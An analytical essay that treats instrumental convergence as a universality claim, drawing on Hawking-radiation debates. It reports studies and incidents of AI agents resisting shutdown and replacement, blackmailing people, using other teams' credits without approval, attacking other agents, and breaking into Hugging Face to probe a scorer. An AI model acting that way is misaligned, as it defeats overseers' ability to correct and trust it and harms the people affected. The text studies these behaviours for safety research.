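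Retaliation deters the agent only if it does the agent enough harm. If the agent becomes stronger and $r$ rises to 2.5, it needs a discount factor above 0.8 to keep the agreement. Once $r$ reaches 3, no agent keeps the agreement, however patient it is.

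## How can a valid universality argument be told from a spurious one?

Physicists have had to answer this question about black holes. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole should glow like any warm body, although nothing that has fallen into it can come out. Astronomers can't check this directly. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would be about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, some 40 million times colder than the microwave radiation that fills the universe. The prediction therefore rests on theory, which has a gap that physicists have tried to close with universality arguments.

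### A prediction that depends on unknown physics

Light waves stretch as they climb away from a black hole's horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. The later a wave reaches a distant observer, the closer to the horizon it started and the more it has stretched. For a black hole with the Sun's mass, the stretching doubles about every 14 microseconds. Two milliseconds after the hole forms, the radiation traces back to wavelengths below the Planck length, about $10^{-35}$ metres, where physicists expect the known theories of matter and gravity to fail. Hawking's calculation still uses those theories at these wavelengths. *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (Gryb, Palacios and Thébault, 2018) quotes the physicist William Unruh, who calls parts of the calculation "mathematically unimpeachable" but "nonsense physically".

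Coarse-graining shrinks most short-distance details in a magnet, but the stretching near a black hole enlarges such details to a size that an observer could detect. We therefore can't assume that they are irrelevant.

Gryb and colleagues say that a universality argument has to show both robustness and universality. A behaviour is robust if it doesn't depend on the microscopic details of one type of system, and universal, in their narrow sense, if it doesn't depend on the type. The critical exponents of water are robust if slightly different forces between the molecules would leave them unchanged, and universal if magnets share them. A black hole's behaviour is robust if it doesn't depend on the unknown physics below the Planck length, and universal if it doesn't depend on differences such as whether the hole formed from a collapsing star or has always existed.

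"On the Universality of Hawking Radiation" compares three families of arguments about Hawking radiation with the renormalization group argument, which scores well on all six qualities in the table.

| Quality | What it measures | Equivalence principle | Horizon symmetry | Altered short waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of robustness | How far microscopic details can vary within one type of system | Low | Moderate | Low for black holes |
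| Physical plausibility | Whether the argument still applies without its idealizations | Low | Low | High |
| Degree of universality | How many types of system it covers | Moderate | Low | High |
| Comprehensiveness | How many measurable quantities it covers | Low | High | Low |
| Empirical support | Experiments on several types of system, or on the approximations | None | None | Some |
| Integration | Whether the reasons for robustness and for universality are consistent | No | No | No |

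The equivalence principle holds that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region. Theory predicts that an accelerating observer in empty space detects heat radiation, so an observer hovering just outside a horizon should detect it too. The radiation in empty space survives some changes to short-distance physics, if they preserve special relativity. But nearly all the radiation that reaches a distant observer comes from waves that were shorter than the Planck length near the horizon, and an argument about nearby detectors doesn't cover those waves.

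The argument from horizon symmetry relies on the equations becoming much simpler close to the horizon. Quantum effects break one of the symmetries of the simplified theory, and a flow of radiation at Hawking's temperature compensates for the broken symmetry. The size of this flow depends only on general properties of the horizon, so it stays the same under many microscopic changes. However, the argument assumes that the horizon is a sharp boundary in a fixed place, which a quantum theory of gravity may not allow, and it leaves out the collapse that forms real black holes.

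### Conditions and counterexamples

Unruh noticed in 1981 that a fluid can have a horizon for sound. If a river speeds up towards a waterfall until the water moves faster than sound, no sound from beyond that point can travel back upstream. Sound waves that escape from just before the point stretch as light does near a black hole. But a fluid consists of atoms, so it has a shortest possible wavelength, and physicists know that a wave's speed depends on its wavelength near that limit.

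Unruh and Schützhold, in *On the Universality of the Hawking Effect*, apply the same idea to black holes. In their model, a wave with frequency $\omega$ and wavenumber $k$ (which is large for short waves) obeys

$$(\omega+vk)^2=k^2-F(k).$$

Here $v$ is the speed at which the fluid, or a freely falling observer, moves towards the hole, in units of the speed of long waves. The function $F$ represents the unknown physics and is negligible for long waves. They find that the number of particles emitted at frequency $\omega$ is proportional to

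$$\frac{1}{e^{2\pi\omega/\kappa}-1},$$

where $\kappa$ measures the strength of gravity at the horizon. This is the spectrum of a warm body, and $F$ doesn't appear in it, just as the couplings of a magnet don't appear in its critical exponents. The derivation does restrict $F$. It must have a power series, for example, and the hole must be much larger than the length at which $F$ begins to matter. If that is the Planck length, a hole with the Sun's mass is about $10^{38}$ times larger.

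Unruh and Schützhold then look for more general conditions. They assume that particles arise only near the horizon, where very short waves stretch into ordinary ones, and show that Hawking's result follows if:

1. any frame of reference that the short-distance physics singles out falls freely into the hole;
2. the very short waves start in their ground state, the state of lowest energy, as a freely falling observer would judge it;
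3. the short-distance physics acts much faster than anything else changes, so that the waves remain in that state.

They also give counterexamples, which they consider neither unphysical nor artificial. Suppose the short waves interact with something that stays at rest relative to the hole instead of falling in. This interaction would only damp the waves in a fluid at rest, but near a horizon it amplifies some of them, as wind raises waves on water, and the spectrum is no longer that of a warm body.

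In another example, very short waves can have low frequencies, so slow changes far from the hole excite them before they reach it. The radiation can depend strongly on the starting state. For particles such as electrons, each state can hold only one particle. At the frequency where $2\pi\omega/\kappa=1$, the expected number of these particles emitted is 0.27 if the short-wave states start empty and 0.73 if they start full. A suitable mixture of empty and full states gives no radiation. Unruh and Schützhold conclude that whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation remains an open question.

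Gryb and colleagues consider this approach the most physically plausible of the three. But $F$ covers only a small part of the possible effects of quantum gravity, since wavelength may have no meaning at the smallest scales. The smooth function that lets one derivation cover both fluids and black holes is realistic for fluids but restrictive for black holes. Gryb and colleagues call this a lack of integration. In the renormalization group, systems in the same basin of attraction flow to the same fixed point, and this single fact applies whether the systems differ in the details of one substance or are as unlike as water and a magnet. They also count Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio as integrated, because the same calculation shows that population size is irrelevant and identifies the species it covers.

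### Evidence that the conditions hold

Field (2021), in *Putting theory in its place*, distinguishes the strength of a universality argument from its relevance to a particular domain. She argues that we should expect to construct a significantly relevant argument only if we know enough about the domain's microphysical structure, can test its large-scale behaviour, or both. Physicists meet both conditions for magnets but so far meet neither for black holes.

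They have tried to get around this with experiments on water waves and ultracold gases, many of which suggest that horizons in these systems do produce a Hawking-like effect. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) connects such results to black holes through a shared assumption, namely that the physics of very short waves hardly affects the spectrum. For illustration, suppose that an experiment is certain to find the effect if this assumption is true and has a 50% chance of finding it otherwise. A positive result then raises the probability of the assumption from $p$ to

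$$\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but one of 1% only to 2% and one of 99% only to 99.5%. The experiment is therefore most informative about an assumption that was moderately plausible beforehand. The paper considers this assumption moderately plausible because Unruh and Schützhold's derivation gives it some support, but the problem of the very short waves leaves it in doubt.

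*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* replies that the reasoning is circular. Connecting a fluid with a black hole requires assuming that the usual framework describes the black hole adequately, which is the very assumption in doubt.

In *What's so special about black hole simulations?* (2025), Nappo and Cangiotti accept part of this criticism. They hold that Unruh and Schützhold's theorem would be evidence for Hawking radiation only with independent evidence that black holes meet its conditions. But they think the charge of circularity would also rule out good inferences, such as Galileo's from patterns of light and shadow to mountains on the Moon. Galileo had to assume, without confirmation, that light behaves there as it does on Earth. In their view, experiments on fluids can provide some evidence if the fluid and the black hole are physically similar in the relevant respects.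 *Building Black Holes* (2023), a doctoral thesis, likewise argues that such experiments can provide significant confirmation if an independently plausible claim links the two systems.

Research on toy agents needs the same kind of link. A simple program that learns to avoid its off switch in a simulated maze is evidence about a commercial AI assistant only if the two have something relevant in common, such as a similar training method. A general theorem provides this link only if someone has checked that the assistant meets the theorem's conditions.

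### Simplicity that the model assumes

The ideal gas law, $pV=NT$, relates a gas's pressure, volume, number of molecules and temperature (in units of energy). It holds to a good approximation for both oxygen and helium, so it is robust and universal in the sense of Gryb and colleagues. Morita concludes that their distinction can't separate the gas law from critical phenomena, and instead compares where the two derivations start. To derive the gas law, physicists assume that molecules take up no space, exert no forces on one another and collide without losing energy. These assumptions remove nearly every difference between oxygen and helium before the derivation starts, whereas a renormalization group derivation starts with the differences still in place.

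The same phenomenon can be given either kind of explanation. Morita points out that the van der Waals equation, an improved gas law that still describes molecules very crudely, also gives an approximate account of the critical point. In that account, too, the simplicity comes from the idealized model. One therefore has to examine the explanation rather than the behaviour.

An idealization of this kind need not be a fault. Physicists can put the size of the molecules and the forces between them back into the gas law, which then reads

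$$\frac{pV}{NT}=1+B\,\frac{N}{V}+\dots,$$

where $B$ depends on the gas and its temperature. At room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the correction is about 0.5% for carbon dioxide and 0.02% for nitrogen, and it shrinks in proportion to the density. So physicists know that the omitted details fade in a thin gas, and how thin the gas has to be. A theorist who begins with idealized agents can defend them in the same way, by restoring what the model left out and showing that it fades.

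### Does expected utility presuppose agreement?

Most theorems about convergence describe agents as maximizers of expected utility. By itself, this description assumes almost no agreement among the agents. A robot that spins in circles forever maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to doing so and 0 to everything else. Gallow's agent Sia, whose desires are random, also maximizes expected utility.

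The agreement comes from the further assumptions that the agent cares only about the final result, not how it gets there, and that more is always better. They are like the ideal gas model's assumptions that molecules have no size and exert no forces on each other. Because the assumptions about the agent remove many differences between goals before the proof begins, the proof can't show that those differences would have stopped mattering without them.

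The description does presuppose that agents do whatever best serves their goals. Thorstad's distinction between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit concerns this assumption. A universality argument for Goal Pursuit has to allow for departures from maximization and establish which of them fade as the horizon grows, because only some do.

Suppose first that an agent is erratic and chooses to gather resources with probability

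$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\tau}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the advantage of gathering and $\tau$ measures how erratic the agent is. If $\Delta$ equals $\tau$, it gathers 73% of the time. If a longer horizon makes the advantage five times as large, it gathers 99.3% of the time, so its erratic behaviour hardly matters any more.

Suppose an agent maximizes perfectly except for a 1% chance at each step of dropping its project for good and waiting for instructions. The chance that it is still pursuing the project is 90% after ten steps, 37% after 100 and about 0.004% after 1,000. A model of the agent that left out this 1% chance would predict its behaviour well on short tasks and badly on long ones.

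Omohundro expects advanced systems to make themselves into near-maximizers as they improve. If they do, that would recover the simplicity, in Morita's terms. But the chance of a lapse at each step has to fall faster than the number of steps rises, or the agent will still abandon most of its longest projects.

### Six verdicts on instrumental convergence

If final goals are the microscopic details, robustness means that an agent's behaviour stays the same when its goal changes. Instrumental convergence is robust in this sense only for restricted families of goals. In Shapiro's theorem the agents share every reward except the terminal one, and in the portfolio theorem they all want money. The counting theorems cover many more goals, but they show only which actions would serve most of them.

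Universality in the narrow sense requires the behaviour to stay the same when the kind of agent or environment changes. Omohundro's claim covers systems of any design, which makes it far broader than any theorem about vanishing differences. A locked door between two laboratories, or an interest rate of zero, is enough to stop the convergence. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers a far wider range of decision rules, including some without goals, but it again establishes only a majority for them.

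The two kinds of result can't be combined for the same choice, even though each is strong where the other is weak, because they rely on opposite facts. The turnpike theorems work because changing the goal no longer changes the choice, while Turner and Tadepalli's theorem works because changing the parameter, for instance the goal, does change the outcome. This lack of integration seems the most serious of the six weaknesses, because it prevents breadth in one argument from making up for narrowness in another.

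The two kinds of result can still apply to different choices by the same agent, as they do for the robot with 99 rooms and an off switch. An argument that combined them would have to derive both the shrinking differences and the majority from the structure of a realistic environment.

The argument for instrumental convergence currently has low physical plausibility. The theorems typically assume a fixed goal and a known set of states, and most describe a single agent whose surroundings don't react strategically. Nobody has added back all the details these assumptions leave out and shown that their effects fade, as physicists did for gases. The example of the agent that sometimes drops its projects shows that even a small omission can reverse the result.

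Comprehensiveness is low too, because different arguments support different items on the usual list of instrumental goals. The power-seeking theorems, for example, support survival, but the portfolio theorem and Gallow's biases do not. The renormalization group, by contrast, gives the exponents for the density, the heat capacity and the correlations in one calculation.

The theorems don't yet predict any number for a real AI system comparable to the exponent 0.326 for a fluid. Experiments on AI agents can therefore show how common a behaviour is more easily than they can show that a particular theorem explains it. A vague prediction is also hard to refute, because an agent that gathers a few resources and one that gathers many both fit it.

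Researchers can run AI systems and observe what they do, an advantage they lack with black holes. They know little about how these systems represent goals, so Field's condition about microphysics is hard to meet, but observation makes a relevant universality argument possible for systems that people can safely test. A system strong enough to resist correction might be too dangerous to test, and weaker systems would have to stand in for it, as fluids do for black holes.

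### Four mistakes

A good definition of "power" leaves open the possibility that agents don't seek it. If "power" means whatever helps an agent to achieve its goal, then every sensible agent seeks power, including a hermit who gives away a fortune to live in peace. The claim that agents seek power is then true by definition and predicts nothing. Turner and colleagues' definition does allow for agents that don't seek power, since they could use it to construct an environment where most goals favour the less powerful position.

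A count of goals depends on how someone has divided the world into states, so it can go wrong. Thorstad's Dreamland and the switched-off robot's log file both reverse a majority by changing the division. An easy check is to divide the states more finely and count again. The portfolio theorem passes this check, because recording which of two bank accounts holds the money adds states without changing any investor's best portfolio. Evidence about what training produces could justify one division over another, but only if it comes before the count.

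A correct proof can also give a wrong forecast if it concerns a limit that real agents never approach. Suppose the difference between the best actions for two goals halves with every ten steps of planning. An agent that plans 20 steps ahead still shows a quarter of the difference, and it would have to plan 67 steps ahead to bring it below 1%. For a black hole with the Sun's mass, the factor of $10^{38}$ in size makes the corresponding error negligible, provided that Unruh and Schützhold's conditions hold. An agent has no comparable factor, and its planning horizon may be no longer than the task it has been given.

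The hardest mistake to notice is overlooking a relevant parameter, because it can be tiny at the scale where people look for it. Suppose an effect of a goal starts at 0.001 and doubles every ten steps. After 30 steps it is 0.008, which a short test would probably miss, but after 100 steps it is about 1. Concern for other people could grow like this in some environments and shrink in others.

Unruh and Schützhold's method offers some protection against spurious arguments. They wrote down the conditions their result needed and looked for plausible physics that would violate them. For agents, a theorist could add a small chance of lapsing, a slight dislike of certain means or a rival who can retaliate, then lengthen the horizon to see whether the effect of the change grows.

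This procedure tests only the details that somebody has thought of. For magnets with short-range forces, the renormalization group also classifies details that nobody has measured, but no comparable classification exists for the ways goals can differ. An argument for instrumental convergence could therefore pass every such test and still omit the parameter that determines what an agent does over a long horizon.

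## Do AI agents with different goals in fact behave alike?

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether AI agents with different goals behave alike. If instrumental convergence is a case of universality, then in a fixed environment the instrumental behaviour of agents with different goals should become more similar at a measurable rate as their horizon lengthens. The nearest experiments, from 2025 and 2026, mostly vary the environment or the model instead. In these experiments, language models sometimes resist shutdown or take resources without permission, and how often they do so depends heavily on the model and the details of the situation.

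### How to test for a shrinking difference

Suppose an agent in a simulated office can start on its task or first gain extra computing time. Researchers give it one of 50 goals, such as translating a book or designing a bridge, and vary the horizon, which is the number of steps before the result is scored. For each goal and horizon, they record how often the agent gains extra computing time in its first ten steps. They ignore later steps because a longer run would give the agent more chances to gain it.

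Let $\sigma(h)$ be the standard deviation of this share between goals at horizon $h$. If the differences shrink exponentially, as they do for the two robots and for most of the investors, then

$$\sigma(h)\approx\sigma_0\,2^{-h/\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the number of steps that halves the spread. A majority claim makes no such prediction. If nine goals in ten always lead the agent to gain computing time and the tenth never does, the spread is 30 percentage points, and it can stay there at every horizon.

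Measuring $\ell$ would take many runs, because chance also makes the shares differ between goals. If the spread due to the goals is 20 points at ten steps and halves with every ten further steps, it is 2.5 points at 40 steps. When the agent gains the time in about half of all runs, chance alone produces a spread of 5 points with 100 runs for each goal, and 2.5 points with 400. Testing 50 goals at four horizons, with 400 runs for each combination, would take 80,000 runs.

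Shares near 100% can also hide a difference in how much agents gain by gathering resources. When a longer horizon makes the advantage of gathering resources five times as large, the erratic agent's share rises from 73% to 99.3%. For an equally erratic agent whose goal makes that advantage twice as large initially, the share rises from 88% to almost 100%. The gap between their shares shrinks from 15 points to less than one, even though the gap between their advantages becomes five times as large. Researchers could detect this difference by charging for computing time and finding the price at which each agent stops buying it.

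The design also needs a version in which the extra time is useless. In the grid worlds of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent reliably fetched a key that opened a door on the way to its goal. But the key still influenced the agent's behaviour when there was no door, so fetching it doesn't prove that the agent did so to open the door.

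Wording is another possible cause. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) adds one of two short texts to the same prompt. One stresses finishing the objective without interruption, and the other requires transparency and compliance with human overrides. The difference between the two rates of instrumental behaviour measures how much wording alone can change what a model does. In the office experiment, researchers could write each goal in several ways and check whether behaviour varies more between goals than between paraphrases of the same goal.

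An agent might also copy behaviour from stories about AI in its training text. To control for this, researchers could make the useful resource an invented token that appears in no story, and change which token is useful from run to run. They could also vary the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding text about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effects of such text but didn't remove them.

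The hardest part of such an experiment is giving the agents different final goals. A prompt that asks for a bridge may give the agent only a task, while its final goal, if it has one, comes from training and might be to do whatever the prompt asks. Fifty prompts would then test fifty tasks but only one final goal. Researchers would also have to train copies of the model to have different goals, then check which goals the copies had learned, because the same training could produce many different goals.

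### Experiments that change goals or values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, come closest to this design. They put 25 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a simulated community and used prompts to strengthen or remove each of ten human values from a standard list in psychology. Each agent needs about one unit of resources a day to survive. Three factories can produce at most 25 units a day between them, and a factory with $n$ workers runs at a fraction

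$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3(n-6)}}$$

of its capacity. If the agents divide themselves evenly, they produce about 17 units, so they can't all live on what they make. They can talk, give resources away or attack one another.

Strengthening or removing conformity had almost no effect on the size of the population. Removing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly, and strengthening the value placed on power kept it low. The change was sometimes abrupt, coming when about a quarter of the agents had lost their benevolence or when about three quarters had a stronger desire for power.

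All these agents have a reason to compete for scarce resources, but the outcome still depended on their values. This counts against convergence across all values, although benevolence is a concern for others, and such a concern can affect behaviour at any horizon. The main measure, population, is a poor test of instrumental behaviour because it depends on what all 25 agents do together. Zhang and colleagues observed deception and power-seeking when they changed the values that mattered most. But using a prompt to remove benevolence is close to instructing agents to behave this way, and these comparisons varied the agents' values but not the horizon.

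Anthropic's 2025 "Agentic Misalignment" experiments placed models in fictional companies and varied both the assigned goal and the threat of replacement. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that the models blackmailed people and leaked information, and that changing the models' awareness of being tested changed their behaviour. Most models still tried blackmail in a version where they had no assigned goal and their replacement was supposed to share their priorities.

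This is weaker evidence that goals don't matter than it appears. An agent whose successor has the same goals loses little by being replaced, so its instrumental reason to survive should have been weaker. If it resists replacement even without that reason, a habit or a desire to survive for its own sake explains the behaviour better. However, some models wrote that they doubted the successor's priorities, which would restore the instrumental reason.

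### Experiments that change the environment or the model

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models on seven office tasks. Each task had eight versions, and each model ran each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can reduce the service's costs and request more money, or it can take a shortcut and use another team's credits without the required approval. Across all the tasks, the agents took shortcuts like this in 86 runs (5.1%). The table gives the rates for six of the eight versions, each with 210 runs.

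| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |

The last two rows are the most informative. Both versions permit the shortcut, but agents rarely took it unless it helped, which suggests that they used it as a means to an end. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish convergence across final goals. Three of the seven tasks account for 85% of the cases, but each task has its own objective and environment, so nobody can tell whether the objective or the environment made the difference.

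The models differed greatly in how often they took shortcuts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took one in about 17% of their runs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did in 168 runs each, though a true rate of up to about 2% could also produce that result. All ten models faced the same tasks and environments, so some difference between the models, perhaps in their obedience, had a large effect.

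*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a simulation where two agents are running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. The percentages match five out of six trials and one out of six, so they are rough. Three related OpenAI models never attacked under either prompt. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) varies the threat to the agent, and reports that an agent that behaved well under normal conditions took risky actions when it faced dismissal if its company kept losing money. Neither experiment varies the agent's final goal, so each can show what triggers the behaviour but not whether agents with other goals would behave the same way.

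### Why 700 agents are not 700 tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

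Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they wanted the automatic scorer to accept a false solution. METR concludes that they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, also finds that this was the most common motive in the agents' recorded reasoning. Other agents joined the attack to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain shared infrastructure and credentials.

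The agents had different tasks but shared the goal of a passing score from the same kind of scorer, much as the investors in the portfolio theorem all want money. Their choice of the same means is therefore not clear evidence of instrumental convergence. Nobody varied the horizon or ran a comparison group with a different objective in the same environment.

The agents also influenced one another. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. If the decisions of $m$ agents have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information as

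$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent decisions. With 700 agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is two. Most of them even shared a model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which is odd for an agent that wants only its own passing score. Some of them had reason to think they could no longer pass, but METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help peers. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, so the incident is better evidence of what these agents could do together than of why agents in general would do it.

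### Imitation, ambiguity and rewards for finishing

At least three other explanations could account for behaviour that looks like instrumental convergence. Each of them makes a prediction that researchers can test.

| Explanation | Test | Prediction if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent imitates its training text | Make an unfamiliar object useful | The agent ignores it |
| The instructions are ambiguous | State which instruction takes priority | The behaviour stops |
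| Training rewarded finished tasks | Offer something useful only after the task ends | The agent ignores it |

Imitation is a plausible explanation for behaviour that doesn't benefit the agent. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of other models. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned to protect others from human data. The experiment by Tice and colleagues shows that training text can have such effects, but it measured misaligned behaviour in general. The useless shortcut in *Instrumental Choices* is evidence against imitation, since an agent that merely imitated stories about AI would have less reason to avoid a shortcut that didn't help.

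The evidence for ambiguity comes mainly from shutdown studies by Palisade Research, which examines dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that some models sabotaged the shutdown at high rates, but that follow-up analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. In the follow-up tests, they stopped resisting when the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority, though not every attempt to clarify the prompt worked completely. They also complied when the shutdown order came after they had finished the problems.

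Some alignment researchers reply that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts that agents will resist shutdown to finish a task, because almost any other task would give them the same reason to resist. That reasoning is fair, but compliance with a clear order suggests that these models put obedience above the task, and whether an agent's goals include obedience can still affect its behavior over a long horizon. An experiment that gave shutdown clear priority and varied both the task and the horizon would show whether this obedience lasts.

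A tendency to finish tasks explains much of what happened in *Instrumental Choices*. The auditors confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut to complete its task, and in 74 of them it had tried the official route first. Such a tendency could also produce instrumental convergence, because an agent that badly wants to finish whatever task it is given has a reason to seek whatever helps with most tasks. But unlike an agent with a distant goal, an agent that wants only to finish today's task has no use for surplus resources, such as computing time that arrives tomorrow.

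In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 76 written scenarios to 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, taken from successive points in its training. Another model judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning, such as a plan to avoid shutdown. The rate was 25.0% after the model learned from example answers and 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. It rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, then fell to 11.8% by the end. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak, against 88% at the end, so the final fall is more certain than the height of the peak.

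The rate did not keep rising, as it should have if rewards for correct results always strengthened instrumental behaviour. This kind of training rewards solving problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, where control over resources rarely helps. Training on projects that last for weeks could raise the rate, and testing successive versions of a model during that training would show whether it does.
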